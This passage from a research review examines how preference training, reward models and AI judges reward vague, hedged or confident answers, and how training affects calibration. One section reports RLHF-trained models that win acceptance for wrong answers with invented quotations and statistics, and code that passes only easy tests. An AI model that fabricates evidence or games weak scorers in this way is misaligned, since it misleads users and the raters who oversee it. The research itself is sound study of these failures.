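Hosking and colleagues also asked whether training on human preferences makes models more assertive. They compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with other models, including Cohere's Command 52B. At a given quality rating, Llama 2's answers sounded more assertive and Command's less so. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have raised assertiveness more than quality.

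The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. The models differed in size, data and training method, and the study didn't compare them with their base models. Cohere had also used preference scores to train Command, though by a different method, so the study didn't compare a model with preference training to one without it.

In the printed examples with no instruction on tone, Llama 2 answered the sloe gin question by warning that making it at home might be illegal and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients. The extract of its answer includes no recipe, while Command listed ingredients and steps. Llama 2, which crowdworkers rated as more assertive on average, could therefore also be more evasive than Command on a harmless request.

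### How far to trust the labels

The audits depend on AI labels for traits that people find hard to judge. Two of the *Feedback Forensics* researchers labelled 101 Chatbot Arena pairs by hand. When both thought one answer was more confident, they picked the same one only 67% of the time, compared with 89% for verbosity. Gemini's labels matched their combined judgement 84% of the time on confidence but only 64% on factual correctness. The AI labels are therefore a poor basis for working out whether raters preferred confidence or correctness.

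Changing the labeller can change the result. On MultiPref, confidence had a strength of 0.06 with Gemini as labeller. In a smaller test on 1,000 of the pairs, with expert choices and GPT-4o mini as labeller, it was 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.26). The choice of pairs and raters may explain part of the difference. But labellers also disagreed about the same answers in Findeis and colleagues' comparison of released models, where Gemini rated GPT-5.1 Chat less confident than GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it clearly more confident.

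Random labelling errors would usually make a preference look weaker than it is, so raters may favour confidence more than the audit suggests. Systematic errors could make the preference look stronger. For example, if Gemini tends to label polished, well-organized writing as confident, some of the measured preference for confidence is a preference for polish.

### Nobody has measured specificity by itself

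None of these studies tests whether raters prefer a specific answer, such as "1937", to a vaguer one, such as "the 1930s". Verbosity and the number of examples are poor measures of specificity, because a long answer with six examples may leave out the date, and "1937" is specific despite being very short.

*Feedback Forensics* leaves specificity out of its list of 40 traits, although the researchers found signs that it belongs there. They used two tools to propose traits automatically from 1,000 MultiPref pairs. Inverse Constitutional AI proposed "provides more detailed explanations", and the researchers identified level of detail as a possible gap in their list. VibeCheck proposed "Detail and Specificity" from the experts' choices and "Specificity" from the non-experts'. These names suggest that specificity helps separate the answers raters chose from those they rejected, but they don't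 distinguish making a claim more exact from making more claims.

The features that Movva and colleagues found come a little closer to testing whether raters reward exact figures, but the results are mixed. HH-RLHF raters favoured specific, actionable details by six points, though the feature occurred in only 5% of pairs and also covers targeted clarifying questions. In PKU-SafeRLHF, giving a specific, concrete tactic or example made almost no difference. Reddit users favoured comments without measurements, exact data and links by seven points. This result is the closest to a test of exact figures, and it is evidence against the idea that people always reward them. But Reddit users were voting on comments by other people, and a comment full of links may put readers off for reasons unrelated to precision.

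An audit of specificity would have to find pairs of answers in which one claim implies the other, as "1937" implies "the 1930s", and record whether each claim is true. Researchers could then test the prediction about wrong dates and correct decades on real choices. Such pairs may be rare in existing data. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can only reveal preferences about traits on which its answers differ. If both answers to the bridge question give a year, for example, the rater can't choose the decade. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, some of which declined to engage, so it could show how raters felt about refusals. Community Alignment used one model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and its features mostly concern topics and values.

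## How reward models and AI judges score vague and hedged answers

Audits of preference data can't easily tell one trait from another. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 AI judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets on 87 attributes. For each attribute, they checked how often the answer that had more of it was also the one the dataset marked as better:

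| The answer with more... | Marked as better |
|---|---|
| confidence | 65.2% |
| breadth | 64.7% |
| depth | 64.7% |
| specificity | 64.1% |
| detail | 63.5% |
| hedging | 54.3% |

Breadth and depth have the same figure, even though covering more topics in an answer of fixed length leaves less room to explore each one. Confidence and hedging are both above 50%. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to reward breadth when the raters wanted depth, and these correlations wouldn't reveal the mistake.

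Researchers can get around this problem with controlled edits, which change mainly one trait of an answer.

### Rewriting an answer twice

In practice, a language model edits the answer to make it vaguer, and it changes other features of the text too. Suppose a reward model gives an answer 5.0 points, any rewriting adds 0.5 by making the text more polished, and vagueness subtracts 0.3. The vague rewrite then scores 5.2, so vagueness appears to raise the score even though it lowers it.

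Bharadwaj and colleagues dealt with this with a method that David Reber and colleagues published in 2025. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to make it vaguer, then rewrite the vague version to make it specific again. They compared the two rewrites and ignored the original. In the example, the rewritten specific version would score 5.5 and the vague one 5.2, which gives the correct difference.

The method assumes that rewriting adds the same amount of polish in both directions and that a second rewrite adds no more. It also can't remove side effects of the instructions. If the instruction to be vague also makes the answer broader, the two versions will differ in breadth however many times the model rewrites them.

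As another safeguard, *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a behaviour to the lower-scoring answer in a pair and removes it from the higher-scoring one, then checks that both scores move as expected.

### Vague answers to research questions

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five traits this way: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For vagueness they used 100 questions about research on language technology, 78 written by people and 22 by a model. They chose research questions because those need detailed answers, so a preference for vague answers would clearly be a fault.

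Four reward models scored the answers. They ranged from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and their developers had trained all four on the same public collection of preference pairs, called Skywork. Three AI judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also compared the two versions, and so did people. The study reports two measures:

- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model favours the version with more of the trait.
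- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority vote of three people. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with whether an answer's expressed confidence matches its accuracy.

On average, the reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs. People chose it much less often, and the reward models disagreed with them on more than half of the pairs, a worse result than random guessing would give. The AI judges also favoured vague answers more than people did, and they differed most from the human votes on vagueness and length.

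A skew of 61% doesn't show how strongly training would push an assistant toward vagueness. As with win rates, a few large penalties could outweigh many small rewards. *DynaCF* (2026) tests reward models with edits to surface features such as formatting and tone, and records both how far an edit moves the gap between two scores and whether it reverses their order. Measuring how far vagueness moves the gap would be more informative than skew.

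The human votes need some caution too. Paid participants judged the other four traits, but the vagueness questions required expertise, so three of the researchers answered those. They knew what the study was about and could probably recognize the vague versions. Even so, vagueness wasn't an obvious fault to them in every pair. Their reported agreement rate implies that they were unanimous on 56 of the 98 pairs with a clear majority and split two to one on the other 42.

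### Vague answers were also broader

For the vague version, GPT-4o was told to write an overview that "sounds comprehensive" by briefly mentioning a wider range of topics, without enough detail about any of them. For the specific version, it was told to pick the most relevant topic and discuss it in more depth, at about the same length.

Covering more topics in less detail is different from replacing "1937" with "the 1930s", which only makes one claim less precise. The additional topics may have raised the reward models' scores, while the loss of detail had no effect or even lowered them. For raters who give credit for each point, the approval model similarly predicted that vague additions raise the score and that making them more specific adds little. The vagueness results fit that prediction but don't test it, because the number of topics and the level of detail changed together.

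Formatting may also have changed. The paper prints one pair of answers about how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer is in prose and discusses named models such as BERT, while the vague one goes through eight labelled topics, from "Objective and Significance" to "Prospective Trajectories". In the separate test of structure, models favoured the more structured version 89.5% of the time. If many of the vague answers looked like this one, part of their advantage could have come from the labels.

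The question in that pair is also very broad. Someone new to the field might reasonably want an overview of eight topics, at least to start. The researchers who voted already knew the field, so an overview was less useful to them.

An experiment could isolate specificity by keeping the number of claims fixed and changing only how exact each one is. For example, "exercise reduces visceral fat" and "exercise helps with weight" each make one claim about the same benefit. If reward models still scored the vaguer claim higher, imprecision itself would be raising the score.

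### Did the training data teach this?

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. Raters had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. On the rewritten test pairs, a trait's presence had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, averaged over the five traits.

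The researchers conclude that reward models turn small imbalances in their training data into strong preferences. This is plausible for structure and jargon, which people favoured in the training data, but less convincing for vagueness. Vagueness correlated with people's choices about as strongly in the training data as in the test pairs, where people and reward models disagreed sharply. If the training-data raters viewed vague answers much as the researchers did, the reward models didn't get their preference from a matching preference among raters.

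Reward models could have learned to favour vague answers indirectly. Raters favoured lists, and broad overviews are easy to write as lists, so a reward model that learned to reward lists might reward overviews too. Testing this would require scoring vague answers written in plain prose.

### Repairing the reward models

As a remedy, the researchers trained the reward models further on 1,000 new pairs that each ranked a vague answer below a non-vague one. To make each pair, they took a Skywork pair in which neither answer was vague, kept the chosen answer, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected one to make it vague.

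Miscalibration on vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 9 to 36), and skew fell by about 30 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Another version, trained on 500 examples each for length, jargon and vagueness, reduced the vagueness skew from about 61% to 38.5%.

So reward models can learn to stop favouring these answers from a fairly small number of examples. But training and testing used the same rewriting instructions, so the reward models may have learned to recognize the kind of overview that GPT-4o writes from those instructions. The study also didn't train an assistant with the repaired reward models, so it doesn't show whether users would get more specific answers.

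The repair could also do harm, because the vague answer is the worse one in every added pair, even though a coarse claim can be better when the facts are uncertain. If a reward model generalized from these pairs to all coarse claims, it would score "the 1930s" lower and make an unsupported "1937" more attractive. A safer set would include questions that the assistant can answer only roughly, and rank the coarse true answer above the exact false one.

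### What hedges do to a judge's verdict

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test of whether AI judges change their verdicts when an answer has a hedge or a strengthener added. The researchers took the 20 most common hedges and the 20 most common strengtheners from the study behind the Marvin trivia game. GPT-4o inserted them into the answers, and people checked that the results sounded natural.

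In one part of the test, a judge sees a factual question, the correct answer and an assistant's reply, and says whether the reply is correct. Hedging should make no difference, because "I'm not sure, but it was Watson and Crick" names the same people as the plain version. These are the percentages of GPT-4's replies that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Correct, no marker | Correct, hedged | Wrong, no marker | Wrong, hedged |
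|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

When hedges were added, GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of the correct answers it had previously accepted. On a different set of replies, from Microsoft's New Bing, its acceptance of correct answers fell by only 6.6 points, so the size of the effect depends on the text around the hedge. Larger models were generally less affected by hedges, although GPT-4o was affected much more than GPT-4 Turbo.

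Of the five judges, only GPT-4 Turbo accepted more wrong answers when they contained a hedge, and it accepted more hedged correct answers too. The other four accepted fewer hedged answers of both kinds, which looks like a reaction to the wording. However, the judges could only mark an answer right or wrong, so they couldn't give partial credit for a useful warning. Some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", also sound like the start of a refusal.

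Strengtheners had smaller effects, and they usually hurt as well. In another part of the test, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction:

| Marker | Llama 3 8B chose the correct response | GPT-4o chose the correct response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 93.3% |
| Hedge on the correct response | 46.8% | 88.3% |
| Strengthener on the correct response | 67.4% | 90.9% |
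| Hedge on the incorrect response | 94.1% | 96.2% |

All five judges were less accurate when only the correct response contained a strengthener such as "definitely", and less accurate still when it contained a hedge such as "I think" instead. Plain statements therefore fared best. Training an assistant on these judgments would do little to encourage strengtheners, but it would encourage dropping hedges. Since people rely on plain statements about as much as on emphatic ones, users could end up as overconfident in the assistant's answers as if it had said "definitely".

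### When neither answer is clearly better

In those comparisons, one response was right and the other wrong, which limits how much a hedge can matter. Preference training often compares answers of similar quality. To test something closer to this, the researchers had Llama 3 70B compare answers from GPT-4o with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers without changing the rest of the content.

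Hedges hardly affected Llama 3 70B's verdicts when it had a correct answer to check against, but they decided many of its verdicts when it didn't. If we convert the two win rates into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, the hedges lowered GPT-4o's score by about 1.6 points. That is almost four times the 0.41-point advantage that turned an even split into 98% to 2% in the earlier calculation, with β at 0.1. Training an assistant with a penalty this large would remove nearly all of its hedges.

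Human annotators were much steadier. Nine of them graded the factual answers, in three groups of three that each saw a different version of the same 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% with no markers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with hedges. The paper concludes that human judges aren't biased against hedges. But these annotators were given the correct answers and only had to check whether the replies matched. Preference raters have to decide which answer is better, often without knowing the truth. In Kim and colleagues' study, people liked a fictional search engine less when it said "I'm not sure".

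### Newer judges

EMBER's judges date from 2024 or earlier. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested some newer ones, along with several reward models. They started from pairs in which people had already picked the better answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote the better answer to have less of some irrelevant trait and the worse one to have more of it. The researchers counted how many of a judge's correct choices this reversed. Two of the traits were assertiveness, as in "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9", and concreteness, meaning specific details such as numbers and technical terms:

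| Judge or reward model | Reversed by assertiveness | Reversed by concrete detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Skywork reward model (Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2) | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Its successor (V2) | 6.3% | 7.9% |

The newer judges and the newer Skywork model resisted both traits much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Some of the remaining reversals are probably noise, because across all twelve traits in the benchmark, rewriting made 384 of Claude's correct choices wrong but 291 of its wrong choices correct. However, the researchers kept a rewritten pair only if another strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the human choice, which would have removed many of the pairs most likely to mislead a strong judge.

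The older Skywork model in the table was also one of the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for vagueness. As a group, those four favoured answers without concrete details, whereas in the table such details led the Skywork model to score answers wrongly. The two results are compatible because the edits were different. Adding numbers and technical terms and mentioning eight topics instead of one both make an answer look better informed, so a reward model that responds to signs of knowledge could score both kinds of answer too highly.

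*JudgeProfile* includes models from 2026, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each judge's overall choices from its comparisons of answers on 87 attributes. On a scale where the average attribute's importance is 1, the correctness of the final answer scored 3.9, specificity 0.59, hedging 0.57 and breadth 0.38. This suggests hedging and specificity matter much less to these judges than correctness. But the figures don't show whether a trait counts for or against an answer, and because they come from ordinary answers, the formula can split importance among related traits.

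The judges also differed from one another, as people do. All 19 judges in one analysis agreed on which of two answers about home workouts was more specific, but only 11 judged that answer better.

A judge's instructions may also matter. Bharadwaj and colleagues' prompt only asked which response was better, and the judge explained its verdict afterwards. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which tests judges such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gives the judge six criteria, including accuracy, and tells it to ignore length. Adding specificity and doubt where it is warranted to the criteria would be easy to try.

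### Why plain generalities score well

The same kinds of models mark down hedged answers and favour vague ones, though both are ways of being cautious. A vague answer such as "Exercise supports health and improves well-being" contains no words of doubt, so it avoids the penalty for hedging. It also mentions several benefits without saying anything that could easily turn out false.

With scorers like these, an unsure assistant loses points by hedging a specific claim and may gain some by giving a broad answer. As in the approval model, once the penalty for hedging is large enough, the assistant can reduce its risk of being caught in an error only by making a less specific claim.

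"I think 1937" is more useful to the user than a confident overview because it gives a date to check and a warning that the date may be wrong. An assistant rewarded for generalities would also give them on subjects it knew well, so users couldn't take them as a sign of doubt.

The evidence for this combination comes mostly from separate experiments, though some of the judges overlap. GPT-4o was a judge in both EMBER and the vagueness study, and the older Skywork reward model was in both the vagueness and assertiveness tests. Other reward models also favour high stated confidence, as the next section describes. A direct test would score a specific and a general version of each answer, both with and without a hedge. It would show both effects if the unhedged general version scored highest and adding "I think" lowered the scores of both versions.

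The combination also probably depends on the question. The vagueness study used questions that invite an overview, where an answer can cover many points instead of going into depth. A question about when a bridge opened leaves less room for that. "The 1930s" is less precise than "1937" but covers no additional points, so it wouldn't benefit from any reward for breadth, and the concreteness results suggest that an exact year might even score higher. The same reward model could therefore favour general answers to open questions and exact guesses on factual ones.

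## Confidence and hedging before and after preference training

If reward models and AI judges give hedged answers lower scores, preference training should make an assistant hedge less. To separate the effect of preference training from that of the fine-tuning before it, researchers need a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved between the two stages.

Researchers also measure confidence in different ways. An assistant might internally give "1937" a probability of 95%, write "I think 1937", and say it is 60% sure when asked for a number. Training could change any one of these without changing the others.

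### Hedges in the GPT-3 family

Zhou and colleagues, who ran the Marvin trivia game, also looked for the source of overconfidence in models available in 2023. They compared three models from the GPT-3 family: a base model, a fine-tuned model and one trained with RLHF. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and most prompts asked them to say how sure they were. The base and fine-tuned models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF model did the opposite.

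The reversal appeared between the second and third models, which suggests that RLHF caused it rather than fine-tuning. But OpenAI didn't publish the training data, so these models may differ in other ways. The Llama 2 family showed a similar reversal overall, although its smallest chat model still hedged its answers more than it strengthened them. The researchers had only base models and finished chat models for this family, so they couldn't separate the effects of the training stages.

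The researchers then searched four preference datasets for epistemic markers. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners such as "definitely" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so raters did not seem to favor them. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than ones with strengtheners. This dislike of hedging is mild, but it is about as large as the 52% to 48% preference that became 69% to 31% in the earlier calculation.

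A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much larger gap. Zhou and colleagues used it to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" Plain statements averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. At these scores, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain statement would be preferred to a hedge more than 99% of the time.

This probably exaggerates the penalty, because the replies were only openings, such as "I think it's", with no city after them. Raters would rarely have compared such fragments, and "I'm not sure, but maybe it's" followed by nothing looks like a failure to answer. EMBER kept the answers in place, so it is better evidence that automated scorers penalize hedges.

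The scores suggest why the RLHF model used so many strengtheners even though neither the raters nor the reward model favoured them. Most prompts included a request to express certainty, which discouraged plain statements, and a strengthener scored 2.68 points more than a hedge. Without such a request, an answer with no marker would score best.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to follow each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10. They compared two fine-tuned models with versions that had also gone through preference training, one through RLHF and the other through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on preference pairs. This isolates the effect of preference training much better than comparing against a base model does. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the fine-tuned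 models gave a range of scores, while the preference-trained ones mostly gave scores near the top.

The researchers suspected the reward models, so they tested them by adding random confidence scores to existing answers. When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence scores, the reward models favoured the copy with the higher score, even for answers that the dataset marked as the worse of a pair.

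Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, both named after PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. In the first, PPO-M, they trained the reward model further on answers with confidence scores attached, teaching it to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. The training program removes the stated confidence s from the reply, gets a score r for the rest, and compares r with a running average of recent scores:

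adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here s runs from 0 to 1. If the average score is 2, a reply that scores 3 gets a reward of 3.8 if it claims 90% confidence and 2.4 if it claims 20%. A reply that scores 1 gets 0.2 at 90% and 1.6 at 20%. Claiming high confidence therefore increases the reward only when the reply is better than average.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B on the common-sense test, when it answered without reasoning first:

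| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Confidence higher on right answers than wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.21 | 59% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.17 | 58% |
| RLHF with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.22 | 51% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 56% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 58% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The last column shows how often a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 50% is no better than chance.

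Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but their figures are mixed. Llama's calibration error fell on four of the six tests when it answered directly, and Mistral 7B's results changed little. Llama's improvement here seems to come mainly from higher accuracy. Its accuracy rose by nearly five points, while its average confidence went from about 93% to 94%, assuming it was overconfident at every confidence level. Llama was already badly overconfident before any preference training.

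The third row is stronger evidence against the reward model. Ordinary RLHF prompts didn't ask for confidence scores, so the reward model's bias toward high ones had few chances to affect training. When the researchers added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, the model began claiming nearly 100% confidence in everything. Its calibration error was higher than before RLHF on five of the six tests.

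Both corrections lowered calibration error with little loss of accuracy, and the corrected models did about as well as the ordinary RLHF model on a general conversation test. But the last column hardly changed. The corrected models expressed less confidence overall without getting better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their right ones. Yona and colleagues' model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer has the same weakness.

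PPO-C's formula also has a flaw. The adjustment is linear in s, so the highest reward always comes from claiming either 0% or 100% confidence. An assistant that is 80% sure of "the 1930s" would get no extra reward for reporting 80%.

### Probabilities at each stage of training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed a model's internal probabilities through four checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. Each checkpoint answered 22,267 short factual questions. The researchers called an answer near-certain if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%:

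| Checkpoint | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Error rate of near-certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The number of near-certain errors rose from 63 to 258, then to 621 and 852. Much of this increase came from the model being near-certain far more often, and its near-certain answers were usually right. But those answers also became less reliable, as the last column, calculated from the other two, shows. Answers with a probability of at least 95% should be wrong no more than 5% of the time, and only the base model met that standard.

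Fine-tuning and DPO each added about four percentage points to this error rate, so someone who compared only the base model with the finished one might have attributed the whole increase to preference training.

The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the same base model has 38 near-certain errors, or as few as 23. The measure also depends on how an answer is phrased. In a second family, based on Mistral 7B, the count fell from 186 to 13 after fine-tuning and then rose to 655 after DPO. The fine-tuned model had started to answer in sentences, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" lowered the average probability.

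*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar change under reinforcement learning with a preference reward model. The probabilities for the first token of an answer became more concentrated than in the fine-tuned model.

Users don't see these probabilities, so they matter mainly through what the assistant writes. *MetaFaith* (2025) measures how well the confidence in a model's wording matches its internal confidence, with higher scores meaning a closer match. Tülu 3 8B averaged 0.40 across ten tests both after fine-tuning and after DPO, but its scores on individual tests moved in both directions. They fell from 0.45 to 0.28 on a broad exam of academic knowledge and rose from 0.18 to 0.28 on science questions. The average also doesn't show whether the wording became more confident. If the wording and the probabilities both moved toward certainty, the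 match could stay the same while the user got a more misleading impression.

### Overconfidence without biased raters

Some of this may come from the training method rather than from anyone's preference for confident answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training the same small model, Qwen3 4B, on identical data. Fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. The DPO pairs didn't reflect raters' style preferences, because the chosen answer was the training label. The rejected answer was a wrong label on classification tasks and blank on trivia questions, so the trivia pairs also taught the model that any answer is better than none.

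*Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports that a model correctly flagged 67.8% of its own errors before DPO, but only 44.7% or 46.3% afterwards, depending on which kind of reasoning the training pairs covered. The researchers suggest that training on answers marked as correct may have made the model more confident even where it should have been unsure.

The Bradley–Terry formula offers one explanation. When raters compare the same two answers many times and disagree, the best-fitting gap between the answers' scores is finite. But if a dataset records only one choice for each pair, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Huang and colleagues show that DPO's pressure to widen the gap weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero. In practice, the developer has to stop the training.

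They tested this by repeatedly training an already tuned version of Mistral 7B on the same preference pairs. Near-certain errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they capped the gap, near-certain errors fell from 1,591 to 1,559 and accuracy didn't change. The cap made little difference after a single pass, so this mechanism matters most when a developer trains for a long time on few pairs.

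Preference training doesn't affect every model's confidence in the same way, however. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, traced stated confidence scores back to training examples to see whether examples about the question's subject influenced the score more than examples that only mentioned confidence. In the finished OLMo 2 models, examples about the question's subject had more influence at 7 billion parameters and less at 13 billion. Later training stages, including DPO, shifted this balance in opposite directions in different models.

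### Wrong answers that people believe

The evidence in an answer can also make it more convincing, even if the wording stays cautious. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 7B received a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on example arguments, then trained it with RLHF. One RLHF run used a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments, and a separate run used one built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, a second model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

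People then judged the outputs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
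| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, though the outputs were barely more correct. Each comparison started from a fine-tuned model, so the change came from RLHF.

One pair of printed answers shows how an argument can become more persuasive without more confident wording. Both answers contain the words "I think Answer B is right", but Answer B is wrong. The earlier model's answer supports this choice with general reasoning about publishers' costs. The RLHF model's answer uses invented quotations with figures for the benefit to the British and Australian economies, and the person judging it cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

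Other researchers later examined the code and found problems that the paper hadn't mentioned. During training, the program cut each story to 482 tokens, although the full stories averaged about 5,000. In most cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given any of the story. About 30% of the programming problems also had descriptions that were too long to fit.

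A model in this position can only guess and then make the guess sound good. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. They then repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using full stories, a newer model and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose with the reward to about 70%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

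The critics didn't repeat the human judgements or rerun the other two experiments. When they went back to the shortened stories and kept the other changes, accuracy was lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose during training. The missing text therefore can't explain the whole difference between the two results.

Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often shortens inputs. They said they had withheld the story from the specialized reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They stood by the claim that the deception was unintended.

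The critics are right that the paper presented this as ordinary RLHF when it isn't, and the size of the effect shouldn't be taken as typical. But the flawed experiment resembles the approval model with a rater who never checks. The assistant doesn't know the answer, the scorer can't check it, and training rewards whatever looks well supported. Someone comparing two dates for an obscure bridge may be in much the same position as that scorer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model was right more often, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

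In a more recent comparison, DPO didn't consistently make errors harder for AI raters to detect. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports how well three AI raters could tell right answers from wrong ones before and after DPO, for a later version of Tülu 3. The raters' score fell from 0.85 to 0.82 on grade-school mathematics and rose by 0.02 or 0.03 on each of three other tests. AI raters may notice different faults than people do.

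### Fitting pragmatic models to language models

Two studies estimate what an assistant gives up when it can't be informative, truthful and agreeable at once, which confidence measures don't show. Both fit extensions of the Rational Speech Act model to language models' choices.

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, had models play a guide advising a tourist who must pick one of three mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of a score for its colour and a score for its pattern. If spots are worth +1, telling the tourist "Spots are +1" can be true and helpful. "Spots are +2" is false, but it may still lead the tourist to the best mushroom. The researchers assume that the guide chooses a statement according to

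utility = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

where honesty is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and helpfulness is the expected value of the mushroom the tourist picks. A guide with λ at 0 cares only about truth, and one with λ at 1 cares only about the result.

When the models could choose any of 30 statements, the trained versions of Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were both more truthful and more helpful than their base versions. Training didn't shift the balance between the two goals in a consistent direction. The estimate of that balance, λ, rose from 0.56 to 0.68 for Llama and fell from 0.55 to 0.50 for Mixtral. In a second experiment, each model had to either make a given statement or stay silent, and the statements put truthfulness and helpfulness in conflict. The trained models balanced the two more evenly than the base models, which leaned toward helpfulness.

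Asking the models to reason first had a larger effect than training did. It raised λ to 0.90 for the trained Llama model and 0.85 for the trained Mixtral model, and most of the models tested made more false statements as a result.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between base and trained models to RLHF, but the comparison also includes instruction tuning. The base models needed extra prompting to produce valid replies, so some of the improvement may come from following the game's rules. The guide also knows every value, so the experiment tests whether a model will say something it knows is false, whereas the assistant in the bridge example has to decide what to say when it isn't sure.

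Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a situation in which people often become less specific. Someone asks what you thought of their cake, and you would give it one star out of five. People who want to be both kind and informative tend to say something like "not amazing", which is true but leaves several ratings open. The model of the speaker has three goals:

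utility = a × information + b × kindness + c × presentation

Information is how well the listener can infer the true rating, and kindness is how good a rating the listener will infer. Presentation is how clearly the words show the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The researchers estimated the weights a, b and c from a language model's choices among eight descriptions.

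The researchers trained eight models, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets and two methods (RLHF with PPO, and DPO). They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers, then measured its weights at regular points during preference training. This separates the effects of preference training from those of the earlier fine-tuning. However, both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the study can't show what a base model would have done.

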